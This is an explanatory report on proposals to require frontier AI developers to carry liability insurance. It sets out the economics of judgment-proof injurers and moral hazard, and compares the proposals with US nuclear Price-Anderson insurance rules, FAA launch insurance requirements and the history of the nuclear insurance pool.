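# Compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI developers and the nuclear precedent

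## What compulsory liability insurance is and why it is proposed for AI

Compulsory liability insurance is cover that a person or company must buy before doing something that could injure other people. Most US states require car owners to have it, and many also require employers to insure against injuries to their workers. Operators of US nuclear power plants must carry it too. In the 2020s, some legal scholars and policy researchers suggested also requiring it of frontier AI developers, which are companies, such as OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws that define these developers set different thresholds, based on computing power, revenue or spending.

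### How a liability policy works

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes to others for harm done to them. For example, a small roofing firm might pay an insurer a premium of $4,000 a year. In return, the insurer promises to pay damages up to a policy limit of $1 million. The firm pays the first $10,000 of any claim itself, which is called the deductible. The policy also has an exclusion, a clause that removes a named cause or kind of loss from cover, in this case pollution.

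A roofer drops a bundle of tiles on a passer-by, and a court orders the roofer's firm to pay her $250,000. The firm pays $10,000 and the insurer pays $240,000. If the court had ordered $1.4 million, the insurer would have paid only up to its limit, and the firm would have had to pay the other $400,000. If the firm's solvents had leaked into a neighbour's well, the insurer would have owed nothing.

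Policies often have two limits, one on the payout for a single underlying mistake and one on everything the insurer pays during the policy period. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim whose data breach leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays $5 million at most, because all the lawsuits come from one breach. A flaw in a widely used AI model could easily lead to many lawsuits over a single mistake in the same way.

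Liability insurance is different from insurance on one's own property. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, has separate entries for the two kinds of car insurance. Auto liability covers injuries to other people and damage to their property, while auto physical damage covers the policyholder's own vehicle. An AI company could likewise insure its data centres against fire for their full value, but that policy would pay nothing to other people harmed by the company's model.

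A liability insurer also owes nothing unless the law makes the policyholder liable. Insurers settle many claims before trial, but they do so based on what they expect a court would order. Under negligence, a victim must show that the injurer failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under either rule, the victim must normally show that the injurer caused the harm, and with AI this may be the hardest step. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many frontier developers may already face negligence claims, but that causation will be very hard to establish unless developers keep thorough records of how they built their systems. If a statute required developers to buy insurance but left liability as uncertain as before, victims might be unable to claim on even a large policy.

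### The judgment-proof problem

An injurer is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. Even a rich company can be judgment-proof if the harm it might do is large enough. If a firm with $1 billion in assets causes a $10 billion loss, it goes bankrupt after paying the first billion, and its victims bear the other $9 billion. The firm therefore has no financial reason to care about losses beyond the first billion.

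*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) sets out the consequences of this for large companies as well as individuals. In one example, an electric utility can lose at most its own assets of $100 million, so it builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

Suppose the $10 billion accident has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size) is $100 million a year, but the firm expects to pay only 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. Suppose also that a safety programme costing $20 million a year would halve the chance of the accident. The programme would reduce expected harm by $50 million a year but the firm's expected payments by only $5 million, so a firm that considers only its own finances would reject it.

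Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, puts the same reasoning in a formula. Let x be what an injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the injurer's assets. Society does best when the injurer minimises

x + p(x)h

but an injurer who is strictly liable minimises

x + p(x) min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is whichever of the two is smaller. When assets are below the harm, the injurer takes too little care, and the shortfall grows as assets shrink. Such an injurer may also take up an activity that does more expected harm than good.

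The problem is milder under negligence, because an injurer who takes reasonable care is not liable at all. If courts treated the safety programme as the standard of reasonable care, adopting it would save the firm the full $10 million it expects to pay each year, compared with $5 million under strict liability. Both savings are less than the $20 million cost, so in this example the firm would not adopt the programme under either rule.

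The firm will not fix the problem by buying insurance voluntarily either, which is the argument for making insurance compulsory. Full cover for the $10 billion accident would cost at least $100 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would go towards losses the firm would never have had to bear. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards harm that person could not pay for anyway. Someone very averse to risk may still buy a policy, but in his model an injurer who cares only about the average outcome never does.

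### What a mandate is for

A legislature can have two purposes in requiring liability insurance. The obvious one is to pay victims when the injurer cannot. In the example, a compulsory policy of $10 billion would cover all of the harm instead of a tenth of it.

The other purpose is to put a price on risk before any harm occurs. Under the compulsory policy, the firm pays a premium of about $100 million a year, excluding the insurer's costs and profit. If the insurer can observe the safety programme working and halves the premium to reflect the lower risk, the firm saves $50 million by spending $20 million, so it adopts the programme. A firm that cannot earn enough to cover its premium will give up the activity. In theory that is the right result, because the expected harm to other people is greater than what the activity earns.

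This effect depends on the size of the policy. If the law required only $2 billion of cover, the programme would cut the premium by $10 million and the firm's expected loss of its own assets by $5 million. The total of $15 million is again less than the programme costs. A mandate with a low limit can therefore compensate some victims without changing the firm's safety decisions.

Shavell thinks the wish to compensate victims probably explains most existing insurance requirements, but he doubts that it justifies them. Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. He cites a survey of the US tort system (the law of compensation for wrongs) in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out. If compensation were the only aim, a mandate would have to work better than fairly simple alternatives, such as victims buying their own insurance or a public fund paying them. Most of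 the argument for AI insurance depends on its ability to price risk, which is harder to do by other means.

A law could instead require injurers to hold enough assets. Many statutes let a company meet the requirement with assets, insurance or a mixture. Shavell compares the two using an activity that has a 10% chance of causing $100 of harm, so the expected harm is $10. Two-thirds of the people who might take it up would gain $5, and the rest would gain $15. Only those who would gain $15 should go ahead. An asset requirement must be at least $50 to deter the others, because someone with less than that expects to lose under $5 and will go ahead. But it also excludes people who would gain $15 but own only $30, for example. If the law requires $100 of insurance, the premium is $10, which anyone with $10 can pay but only those who would gain $15 will want to pay.

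So insurance can screen out the wrong activities without excluding everyone of modest means. But this ranking can change. In Shavell's model, people could influence only how likely an accident is. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* reworked the model for people who can influence how bad an accident is, and found that banning judgment-proof people from the activity completely could be best.

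### Moral hazard

The pricing argument assumed that the insurer could see the safety programme. If it cannot, insurance may do harm through moral hazard, the weakening of a policyholder's reason to take care once an insurer bears the loss. This is an old objection to liability insurance in general. Shavell (2000) observes in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* that the law makes people pay damages partly to discourage bad conduct, but with insurance, the insurer pays instead. The Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently for this reason.

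Shavell's nuclear example shows how a mandate could reduce safety. A utility worth $200 million has to buy a $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot easily tell how well the utility trains its operators, better training will not lower the premium, and the insurer pays for an accident either way. The utility may then spend less on training than it would without the policy, when an accident could cost it its own $200 million. Similarly, in the earlier example, the uninsured firm gained $5 million from the safety programme, but a fully insured firm gains nothing from it if the insurer cannot see what the firm does.

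A less familiar version applies to an injurer whom an accident would bankrupt with or without insurance. The payout does not protect this injurer's assets, and the premium reduces them. Someone with $200,000 who spends $30,000 on a premium has $170,000 left to lose, and so has slightly less reason to be careful.

Insurers can limit moral hazard by setting deductibles so that the policyholder shares the loss, charging each customer according to its own risk, carrying out inspections, and refusing cover to anyone who will not follow a safety standard. Trout calls it a "net regulatory effect" when these efforts reduce harm by more than the moral hazard adds to it. Whether they do depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's model, the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement when insurers can see how much care a policyholder takes, but either may be better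 when they cannot.

### The case for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) is the fullest proposal to apply the nuclear model to AI. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to insure against that liability.

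Trout gives four reasons for making the insurance compulsory. First, developers are to some extent judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay all the damages they might owe. Second, the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay a definite amount now instead of facing an uncertain bill later. Third, a mandate stops safer companies from staying out of the pool, which keeps premiums down and spreads the risk. Fourth, insurers with money at stake would study the risk, inspect developers and press them to adopt better practices. The point about spreading risk looks weak because there are only a few frontier developers. The argument depends much more on insurers acting as private inspectors, and to do that they would have to learn to judge a technology that its own makers do not fully understand.

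Trout later changed the emphasis. By 2025 he saw little evidence that the largest developers were judgment-proof, and he relied more on competitive pressure, overconfidence and the temptation to leave costly safety research to rivals. (He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, which he says did not fund the research.)

AI developers already buy liability insurance. According to Trout, general liability cover is practically a condition of selling to large businesses, and brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false output or copyright infringement. But insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to their policies. Trout also thinks current policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, all of which are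 forms an AI catastrophe might take. A mandate for ordinary claims would change little, so the proposal matters mainly for the very large losses that nobody insures today.

### Who stands behind the insurer

An insurer that promises to pay $1 billion must be able to raise that much. It collects premiums from many customers and holds capital against a bad year, but it will risk no more than a modest part of that capital on one event. To take on more, it buys reinsurance, which NAIC's *Reinsurance* describes as "insurance for insurance companies". The insurer passes part of the premium to a reinsurer, which agrees to pay part of the losses. Reinsurers can also buy reinsurance, so the losses from a single large accident are spread across many companies, often in several countries.

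Capacity is the total limit that insurers are together willing to offer for a risk. If twenty insurers will each put up $50 million, counting what they can pass on to reinsurers, capacity is $1 billion, and a law that demands $10 billion will not make the rest available. Insurers tend to offer less for a risk they cannot estimate, or for one that could hit many of their customers at once, and frontier AI may well be both. One US nuclear rule deals with a similar gap by requiring clean-up cover equal to a fixed sum or to whatever private insurers offer, whichever is smaller. For AI, the question is therefore both whether a law may require developers to carry the cover and whether anyone would sell it to them.

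## How nuclear and space-launch rules set the amount of cover

US law already requires insurance for running a nuclear reactor and launching a rocket, two activities in which one accident could do enormous damage. Insurers may offer less cover than an accident would cost, so both sets of rules base the required amount partly on how much cover insurers will sell. A nuclear plant operator needs two kinds of insurance, and each has its own formula for the required amount.

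### Cleaning up the reactor site

Under 10 CFR 50.54(w), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation, a reactor operator must carry clean-up insurance for each site of $1.06 billion or the amount private insurers generally offer, whichever is smaller. If insurers offer only $700 million, for example, the operator must buy $700 million.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactor operators to carry insurance that pays their own costs of making a damaged reactor safe and removing radioactive contamination from the site. This is not liability insurance, so a farmer ten miles away whose land became unusable could not claim from it. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, does not require this cover, as the NRC points out. The NRC introduced the requirement after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, because it feared that an operator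 might be unable to pay for the clean-up.

The public still benefits indirectly, since a reactor that nobody can afford to stabilise may harm people outside the site. The regulation therefore controls how the operator spends the money. If stabilising the reactor and cleaning the site will cost more than $100 million, the insurance money must go first to making the reactor safe and then to decontamination under a plan the NRC approves. This priority lasts 60 days, and the NRC can extend it. Only money not needed for those tasks can go to the owner's other losses.

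The duty to buy insurance is also weaker than the formula suggests. An operator must take "reasonable steps" to obtain insurance that is available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms, or show the NRC that it has equivalent protection. An operator that took those steps and found no insurer has arguably complied. The regulation does not specify who decides how much insurance is "generally available". If an operator's cover later drops below the required amount, it has 60 days to take all reasonable steps to restore it. Each April it must report to the NRC how much cover it holds and who provides it.

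Inflation has weakened the requirement further. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) gave the same figure of $1.06 billion when operators had to carry $200 million of primary liability insurance. That liability requirement has since risen to $500 million. The regulation describes $1.06 billion as part of a minimum, but because the formula takes the lesser of two amounts, the fixed sum is also the most that the law can require. If nobody updates it, the requirement shrinks in real terms even when insurers are willing to offer more.

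In March 2026 the NRC adopted Part 53, which *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) describes as a voluntary alternative route to a licence for commercial reactors. Its clean-up rule, section 53.1720, has nearly the same wording as 50.54(w). But *Insurance required to stabilize and decontaminate plant following an accident* (eCFR) adds "an amount based on plant-specific estimates of costs" after the $1.06 billion. This phrase could either explain the $1.06 billion or add a third amount to the comparison.

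The required minimum seems more likely to be each plant's own estimated clean-up cost. One national figure cannot be specific to each plant. Part 53 also replaces the $100 million trigger for the clean-up priority with one-tenth of the required minimum, which makes most sense if the minimum varies. On this reading, a small reactor with an estimated clean-up cost of $200 million would need only $200 million of insurance, and the priority would start at $20 million.

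More changes may follow, because the NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under a presidential order. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists a planned proposal on very small reactors that affects both Part 50 and Part 140, which contains the liability amounts.

### Liability to the public

Section 170 of the Atomic Energy Act, which contains the Price-Anderson provisions, governs insurance for harm to other people. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* requires an operator to carry as much liability insurance as private sources offer, unless the NRC sets a lower amount. But for reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, the NRC must require "the maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms from private sources".

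This formula contains no fixed sum, so only the market limits the requirement. If insurers offered $2 billion of cover at a reasonable price, the operator of every large plant would have to buy that much. This cover is the primary layer, which pays first after an accident.

In practice, the insurer sets the figure for "the maximum amount available". In July 2023 American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which writes nuclear liability policies on behalf of its member companies, notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that its maximum would rise from $450 million to $500 million on 1 January 2024. The NRC changed the amount in 10 CFR 140.11 with effect from the same day. It explained in *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023) that the statute left it no discretion. It did not invite public comment, because no comment could have changed the amount. The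 previous rise, from $375 million to $450 million, took effect in January 2017.

The NRC does not appear to have applied the words "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms" in this decision. It published no premium, did not discuss whether $500 million was good value, and did not ask whether another insurer might have offered more. Accepting the insurer's figure keeps the process quick and avoids arguments about price, but it also lets the insurer determine, by letter, how much cover its customers must buy.

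The liability requirement would adjust less smoothly if insurers withdrew, because the regulation sets a flat $500 million. The amount required under 50.54(w), by contrast, falls as soon as less insurance is generally available. If ANI cut its limit to $300 million, operators would have to cover the remaining $200 million another way until the NRC changed the amount or granted exemptions.

The eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* allows operators to use insurance, their own resources, another NRC-approved method, or a mixture. An operator that relies on insurance files a copy of its policy along with a certificate from the insurer. One that relies on its own money files three years of financial statements and must show that it clearly has enough. A site with several reactors needs only one primary amount of cover, as long as the policy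 covers all of them.

Section 170(a) makes financial protection a condition of the licence to operate a power reactor. The main sanction for inadequate protection is that the NRC may suspend or revoke the licence, which is a powerful threat because the plant cannot legally run without it.

The Act also makes it easier for victims to establish liability. For an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", its term for certain serious accidents, the NRC may require insurance policies to waive defences about whether the operator was at fault. Victims would then not have to prove negligence, but would still have to show that the accident caused their injuries.

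### What smaller reactors owe

For smaller reactors, the NRC uses fixed amounts and a formula instead of the insurer's maximum. A reactor with a thermal power (the heat it produces) of up to 10 kilowatts needs $1 million of protection. One producing more than that, up to 1 megawatt, needs $1.5 million, and most reactors between 1 and 10 megawatts need $2.5 million. For the rest, the amount is

x = B × P

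where B is $185 for each kilowatt of thermal power and P is a population factor between 1 and 2. The result can never be below $4.5 million or above $74 million.

For a reactor with 250,000 kilowatts of thermal power, which might generate about 80 megawatts of electricity, B is $46.25 million. To find P, the population factor, the operator draws a circle around the reactor with a radius in miles equal to the square root of its thermal megawatts, here about 16 miles. It then divides the population of each community inside the circle by the square of its distance from the reactor in miles. A town of 40,000 people five miles away counts for 1,600, and a town of 10,000 people ten miles away counts for 100. The total of 1,700 gives a P of 1.2, so the operator needs $55.5 million of protection.

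Unlike the rule for large reactors, this formula accounts for how many people an accident could affect. But the rate of $185 per kilowatt comes from a schedule, and the regulation does not link it to any estimate of what an accident would cost.

For these reactors, the federal government, through the NRC, agrees to pay up to $500 million of liability above the required protection. It reduces that amount once the required protection exceeds $60 million. In the example, $55.5 million of private protection and $500 million from the government total $555.5 million, which is also the limit on liability. Non-profit educational institutions need no financial protection for their educational reactors, and the government covers their liability above $250,000.

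A reactor just below the 100-megawatt threshold needs at most $74 million of private protection, while one just above it needs $500 million and must also promise to help pay for accidents at other plants.

### The retrospective layer

That promise forms a second layer of cover. A retrospective premium is a payment that every member of an industry owes only after one member's accident costs more than the primary layer covers. After an accident that costs more than $500 million, the operator of each large reactor, including the one that had the accident, owes an equal share of the excess, up to a maximum for each reactor.

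Section 170 sets the maximum at $95.8 million per reactor for each accident, before inflation. Congress requires an inflation adjustment every five years, and according to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023), the 2023 adjustment raised the maximum by almost 25%. It now stands at $158,026,000. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, reports that 95 reactors belong to the scheme. If all of them pay in full, the layer raises

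95 × $158.026 million = $15.01 billion

Together with the $500 million primary layer, this gives $15.5 billion. If claims and legal costs exceed even that, each reactor owes a surcharge of up to 5% of its maximum premium, or $7.9 million. Across 95 reactors the surcharge adds

95 × $7.9 million = $0.75 billion

so the total is about $16.3 billion. The industry's liability stops there.

If an accident costs $3 billion, ANI's policy pays the first $500 million. The remaining $2.5 billion is split among 95 reactors, which comes to $26.3 million each. An operator owes at most $24,714,000 per reactor in one calendar year for the same accident, so it pays that much in the first year and the other $1.6 million in the second. After the worst accidents, the full premium would take seven years to collect, and the whole industry would pay at most about $2.3 billion a year.

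If the annual limit on premiums leaves too little to pay valid claims, the NRC must ask Congress for funds or, where Congress has approved it, borrow from the Treasury. Later premiums repay the advance with interest, so the government may lend money to the scheme even when the industry bears the whole loss.

Each year, every operator must show the NRC a guarantee that it can pay the premiums it may later owe. This can be a surety bond (another company's promise to pay if the operator does not), a letter of credit, a loan facility, government securities in escrow, or accounts showing that it could find the cash within three months. If the operator fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and claim the money from its property. The NRC can then suspend the operator's licence if it is able to reimburse the NRC but does not.

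The size of this layer depends on the number of members. The total falls by about $158 million whenever a reactor leaves the scheme, and five reactors paying the same premium would raise less than $0.8 billion. This is a difficulty for an industry as small as frontier AI.

Nobody has a firm obligation to pay claims above $16.3 billion. The Act commits Congress to review the accident and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public, and Congress may raise some of the money from the nuclear industry. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the President has 90 days to submit an estimate of the excess and one or more compensation plans. After that finding, the insurers and others who must pay need the court's approval to pay out more than 15% of the limit. This stops early claimants from using up the money before people with injuries that appear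 later, such as cancers, can claim.

### Exemptions and end dates

The NRC can release plants from these requirements when the risk falls. A notice in the Federal Register (2016), the government's daily journal, describes a request from the owner of a permanently closed reactor to cut its clean-up insurance from $1.06 billion to $50 million. The owner argued that an accident was much less likely, and would do much less harm, now that the reactor contained no fuel. InsuranceNewsNet's *Federal Register Extracts* (2024) reported that the NRC allowed the owners of the Palisades plant in Michigan to lower their primary liability insurance from $450 million to $100 million and leave the retrospective layer.

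Neither a fixed sum nor a market maximum depends on the condition of a particular plant, so the same amount applies to a reactor at full power and to one that has shut down permanently. These exemptions compensate for that weakness by allowing an individual plant's risk to affect the amount.

Congress amended section 170 in 2024, and its provisions for the government to indemnify new licensees and Department of Energy contractors now run until the end of 2065. A plant that received its construction permit before that date keeps its indemnity afterwards. The duty to carry financial protection, in subsections (a) and (b), has no end date.

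### Commercial space launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches and re-entries. Under 51 U.S.C. 50914, a licence holder must have liability insurance, or show that it can pay in another way, for the maximum probable loss to third parties (people and companies with no part in the launch) and to the government for damage to its property.

The U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* then limits how much cover the FAA can demand. For third-party claims, the limit is $500 million or the most liability insurance available on the world market at reasonable cost, if that is less. For government property, the fixed sum is $100 million, with the same market test. The required third-party cover is therefore

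min(L, $500 million, M)

where L is the maximum probable loss and M is what the world market offers at reasonable cost. So a lesser-of formula does apply here to liability insurance for harm to the public. On this point the launch statute is a closer precedent for AI than 50.54(w), which covers only the operator's own clean-up.

The launch rule requires the regulator to estimate what an accident would cost, which neither of the main nuclear formulas does. The eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines maximum probable loss as the largest loss from injury or property damage that one can reasonably expect from the launch. A loss to third parties counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million. For losses to government property and personnel, the threshold is one in 100,000.

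Suppose the FAA estimates that a launch has a one in 100,000 chance of causing third parties at least $20 million of harm, a one in ten million chance of at least $150 million, and a one in a billion chance of at least $2 billion. The maximum probable loss is $150 million, and the $2 billion accident is too unlikely to affect the requirement. If the FAA used the one in 100,000 threshold for third parties as well, the company would need only $20 million of cover. The required cover therefore depends heavily on the threshold and on how well anyone can estimate such small probabilities.

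The company first asks the FAA for a determination and submits the required information about the launch. The FAA consults the federal agencies whose people or property could be at risk and normally has 90 days to issue its figure. It can amend the figure if new information arrives before the activity ends. If $150 million of cover is available at reasonable cost, the company must carry $150 million. If the maximum probable loss were $800 million, it would need at most $500 million.

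The FAA, a public body, also decides how much insurance the world market offers at reasonable cost, whereas the NRC effectively leaves that judgement to ANI. The statute does not define "reasonable cost" either. It requires a yearly review of the fixed sums in light of changes in expected liability and in the availability of insurance, and any proposed adjustment takes effect 30 days after a report to Congress. The sums in both the statute and the regulation were still $500 million and $100 million in 2026.

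The FAA sets conditions for the policy as well as the amount of cover. The insurer must normally pay from the first dollar, so a company can have a deductible only if it has set the money aside. The insurer must pay even if the launch company is bankrupt, has broken the terms of the policy or has not paid its premium. The policy must list each exclusion and protect the company's customers and contractors, as well as the government. These conditions make the cover more dependable for victims, but they also remove some of the insurer's usual ways of making a policyholder careful, such as the threat of refusing a claim after a breach.

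Cover for an orbital launch lasts until at least 30 days after the rocket releases, or tries to release, its payload. The companies involved in a launch must agree to bear their own losses instead of suing one another, which leaves more of the insurance to pay outsiders' claims.

For licensed launches, the U.S. Code provides for the federal government to pay successful third-party claims above the required insurance, up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or more than $3 billion today. The government does not pay for harm that results from the licence holder's wilful misconduct. If the launch in the example caused $900 million of damage, the insurer would pay $150 million and the government could pay the other $750 million. When the FAA underestimates the maximum probable loss, the cost therefore falls mainly on taxpayers, as long as the damage stays within the federal limit.

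Under the eCFR provisions on these payments, the government also covers claims that the policy excludes, provided the exclusion is "usual", meaning that nobody will insure the risk at reasonable rates. The company must certify that such insurance is unavailable. After the required policy period ends, the government can pay eligible claims from the first dollar. The nuclear rules for large reactors have no equivalent, because the industry itself provides the second layer of cover.

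### The rules side by side

The formulas can give very different results in the same market. Suppose insurers will sell up to $300 million of cover for each risk at a reasonable price. A nuclear plant operator then needs $300 million for clean-up and, once the NRC has updated its regulation, $300 million for liability. A rocket company with a maximum probable loss of $150 million needs only $150 million. If insurers offer $2 billion, the operator needs $1.06 billion for clean-up and $2 billion for liability, while the rocket company still needs $150 million. If insurers offer nothing, none of the three formulas requires any insurance.

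| Rule | What is insured | Fixed sum | Market test | Who decides the amount | What lies above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor clean-up, 10 CFR 50.54(w) | The operator's cost of stabilising and decontaminating its own site | $1.06 billion | What is generally available from private sources, if less | The NRC set the fixed sum; the text names nobody to measure the market | The operator's own money |
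| Reactor clean-up under Part 53, 10 CFR 53.1720 | The same | $1.06 billion, or possibly a lower estimate for the plant | The same | The same, perhaps with an estimate for each plant | The operator's own money |
| Large reactors, primary layer, section 170(b) and 10 CFR 140.11 | Liability to the public | None in the statute; $500 million in the regulation since January 2024 | The maximum available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms | The NRC, following the insurer's stated maximum | The retrospective layer |
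| Large reactors, retrospective layer | Liability to the public above the primary layer | About $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5% | None | Congress, with inflation adjustments every five years | No firm obligation; Congress reviews the accident |
| Smaller reactors, 10 CFR 140.11 and 140.12 | Liability to the public | $1 million to $74 million, by size and in some cases nearby population | None in the regulation | The NRC, by schedule and formula | Federal indemnity of up to $500 million |
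| Space launch, third parties, 51 U.S.C. 50914 | Liability to people outside the launch | Maximum probable loss, up to $500 million | The most available on the world market at reasonable cost, if less | The FAA | For licensed launches, federal payment of up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars |
| Space launch, government property, 51 U.S.C. 50914 | Damage to federal property | Maximum probable loss, up to $100 million | The same | The FAA | The government generally bears its own further loss |

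## What nuclear insurers offered, charged and paid

The nuclear rules depend on what insurers are willing to sell. US insurers began covering reactors in the 1950s with no record of losses to price from, and any insurer considering frontier AI today is in the same position. The nuclear insurers have sold cover ever since, and it has been profitable, but they have never offered more than a small fraction of what a severe accident could cost.

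### How the pool works

A car insurer has many customers and frequent accidents, so it can estimate next year's losses from past ones. A nuclear insurer has few customers and a very small chance of an enormous loss. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, describe how insurers responded by pooling, with each company taking a fixed share of every policy. In 1956 they offered $60 million of cover, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. (The report was written for the NRC, but ANI supplied much of its material on insurance, so it is partly the insurers' own account.)

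Two pools once wrote nuclear liability insurance. A 1977 policy in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 140.109 Appendix I* names them as the Nuclear Energy Liability Insurance Association, which later became ANI, and Mutual Atomic Energy Liability Underwriters. ANI is now the only pool that does, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a joint underwriting association, through which many insurers share a risk that none would take alone. It collects premiums and handles claims, but its members provide the money to pay those claims. Each member owes only its own share of a loss, so if one fails, the others do not have to cover its share.

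In 2019 the 23 members kept 66% of the exposure under each policy and passed 6.9% to reinsurers around the world. The other 27.1% went to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders in the nuclear industry. The industry's own insurer therefore covered about $122 million of the $450 million in private insurance that each large plant then had to buy.

The members' share of the $450 million limit was $297 million, or an average of $13 million each. Together they had more than $300 billion of surplus (assets beyond what they owed), so a total loss at one site would have cost them about 0.1% of that surplus. They could afford to offer more, so the limit seems to reflect how much they want to risk on reactors.

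But the members have become willing to keep more of the risk themselves. In 1998 they kept 31.1% of a $200 million limit, or $62 million. When ANI raised the limit by $75 million in 2017, they kept the whole increase. Trout thinks this shows that insurers have become more confident in their judgement of the risk, even though they still have very little loss data. ANI gives a similar explanation, but says it does not always know why a member accepts more or less risk.

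Two features of the market make it easier for insurers to commit money. Other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so an insurer knows that its exposure comes through the pool. And the policy for a nuclear site covers anyone whose actions contributed to an accident, except the federal government. Without this, every supplier would want its own policy. Insurers might then have to pay under several policies for the same accident, and they say they would offer less under each.

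### Seventy years of capacity

ANI and its predecessors raised their limit twelve times between 1957 and 2024. The last column of the table gives each new limit in 2019 dollars. The figures up to 2017 come from ANI, and the 2024 figure is an estimate that adjusts for a rise of just over a fifth in US consumer prices since 2019.

| Year of new limit | Limit ($ million) | In 2019 dollars ($ million) |
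|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 546 |
| 1966 | 74 | 584 |
| 1969 | 82 | 571 |
| 1972 | 95 | 581 |
| 1974 | 110 | 570 |
| 1975 | 125 | 594 |
| 1977 | 140 | 591 |
| 1979 | 160 | 563 |
| 1988 | 200 | 432 |
| 2003 | 300 | 417 |
| 2010 | 375 | 440 |
| 2017 | 450 | 450 |
| 2024 | 500 | about 410 |

ANI's maximum cover has fallen by about a quarter in real terms since 1957, so Trout understates the decline in saying that it has not substantially increased after inflation. Its real value fell even further between increases. Just before the 2003 rise, the $200 million limit was worth about $278 million in 2019 dollars, half of what insurers had offered in 1957.

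Requiring "the maximum amount available" therefore did not make capacity grow. After decades of experience without a catastrophic loss, insurers still offered less in real terms than when they started.

The pool did provide stability. It raised its limit after the Three Mile Island accident with only modest price increases, and it kept selling coverage in the mid-1980s, when many American businesses could hardly buy liability insurance at any price.

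The main exception followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Several members left the pool, and ANI put terrorism cover for all its customers under one shared limit. It restored separate limits after Congress created a federal reinsurance scheme for terrorism in 2002, and says it would probably return to a shared limit if that scheme ended. An insurer can therefore keep or raise its headline limit while reducing cover for a particular cause.

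ANI's limit also may not be the most the world market could supply. According to figures from 2019, operators in Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands each had more than $1.3 billion of non-government money available for an accident, about three times ANI's limit. Some of that may be the operators' own money, so the comparison does not prove that US plants could have bought more insurance. But it is a reason for a regulator to check an insurer's stated maximum.

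### How ANI sets a premium

Arceneaux and colleagues report that nuclear underwriters still rely mainly on judgement more than sixty years after the first policy, because there have been too few losses for statistical analysis. Underwriters try to charge each plant fairly compared with the others by considering the reactor's type, use, size, containment building and operating history, and the number of people and value of property nearby.

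In 2019 the average premium for the full $450 million of cover was $987,000 a year for a site with one reactor, $1.5 million for a site with two and $1.9 million for a site with three. Extra reactors cost less because they share the same limit. By 2025 the average for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or about 22 cents per $100 of cover, the same rate as in 2019.

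Operators also pay two smaller charges. In 2019 a separate policy for injury claims by nuclear workers cost $67,000 per reactor. Another $30,000 paid for running the retrospective layer and for ANI's promise to cover a small amount of unpaid premiums.

ANI also adjusts premiums for how well a plant is run. According to Trout, ANI's inspections produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. The factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with a usually private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. This is fairly good evidence that an insurer can tell better-run plants from worse ones without a record of serious accidents.

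The effect on price may still be small, because a nuclear premium usually depends most on the plant's size and location, which an operator can hardly change after building it. This does not show whether the inspections make plants safer.

### Returning premiums when losses are low

Nobody could calculate the right price in advance, so the insurers corrected it afterwards. Under the Industry Credit Rating Plan, ANI puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve that can be used only for claims and the cost of handling them. The other 25% pays for administration, engineering, taxes, brokers' commissions and profit. After ten years, ANI returns part of the reserve to policyholders, and the amount depends on the whole industry's claims.

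From the start of the plan through 2008, ANI collected $1.68 billion in premiums and put $1.26 billion of it into the reserve. It later returned $782 million, or 62% of the reserve. The share returned varied widely by premium year, and policyholders got back 92% of their reserve payments from 2008 but 21.5% of those from 1989.

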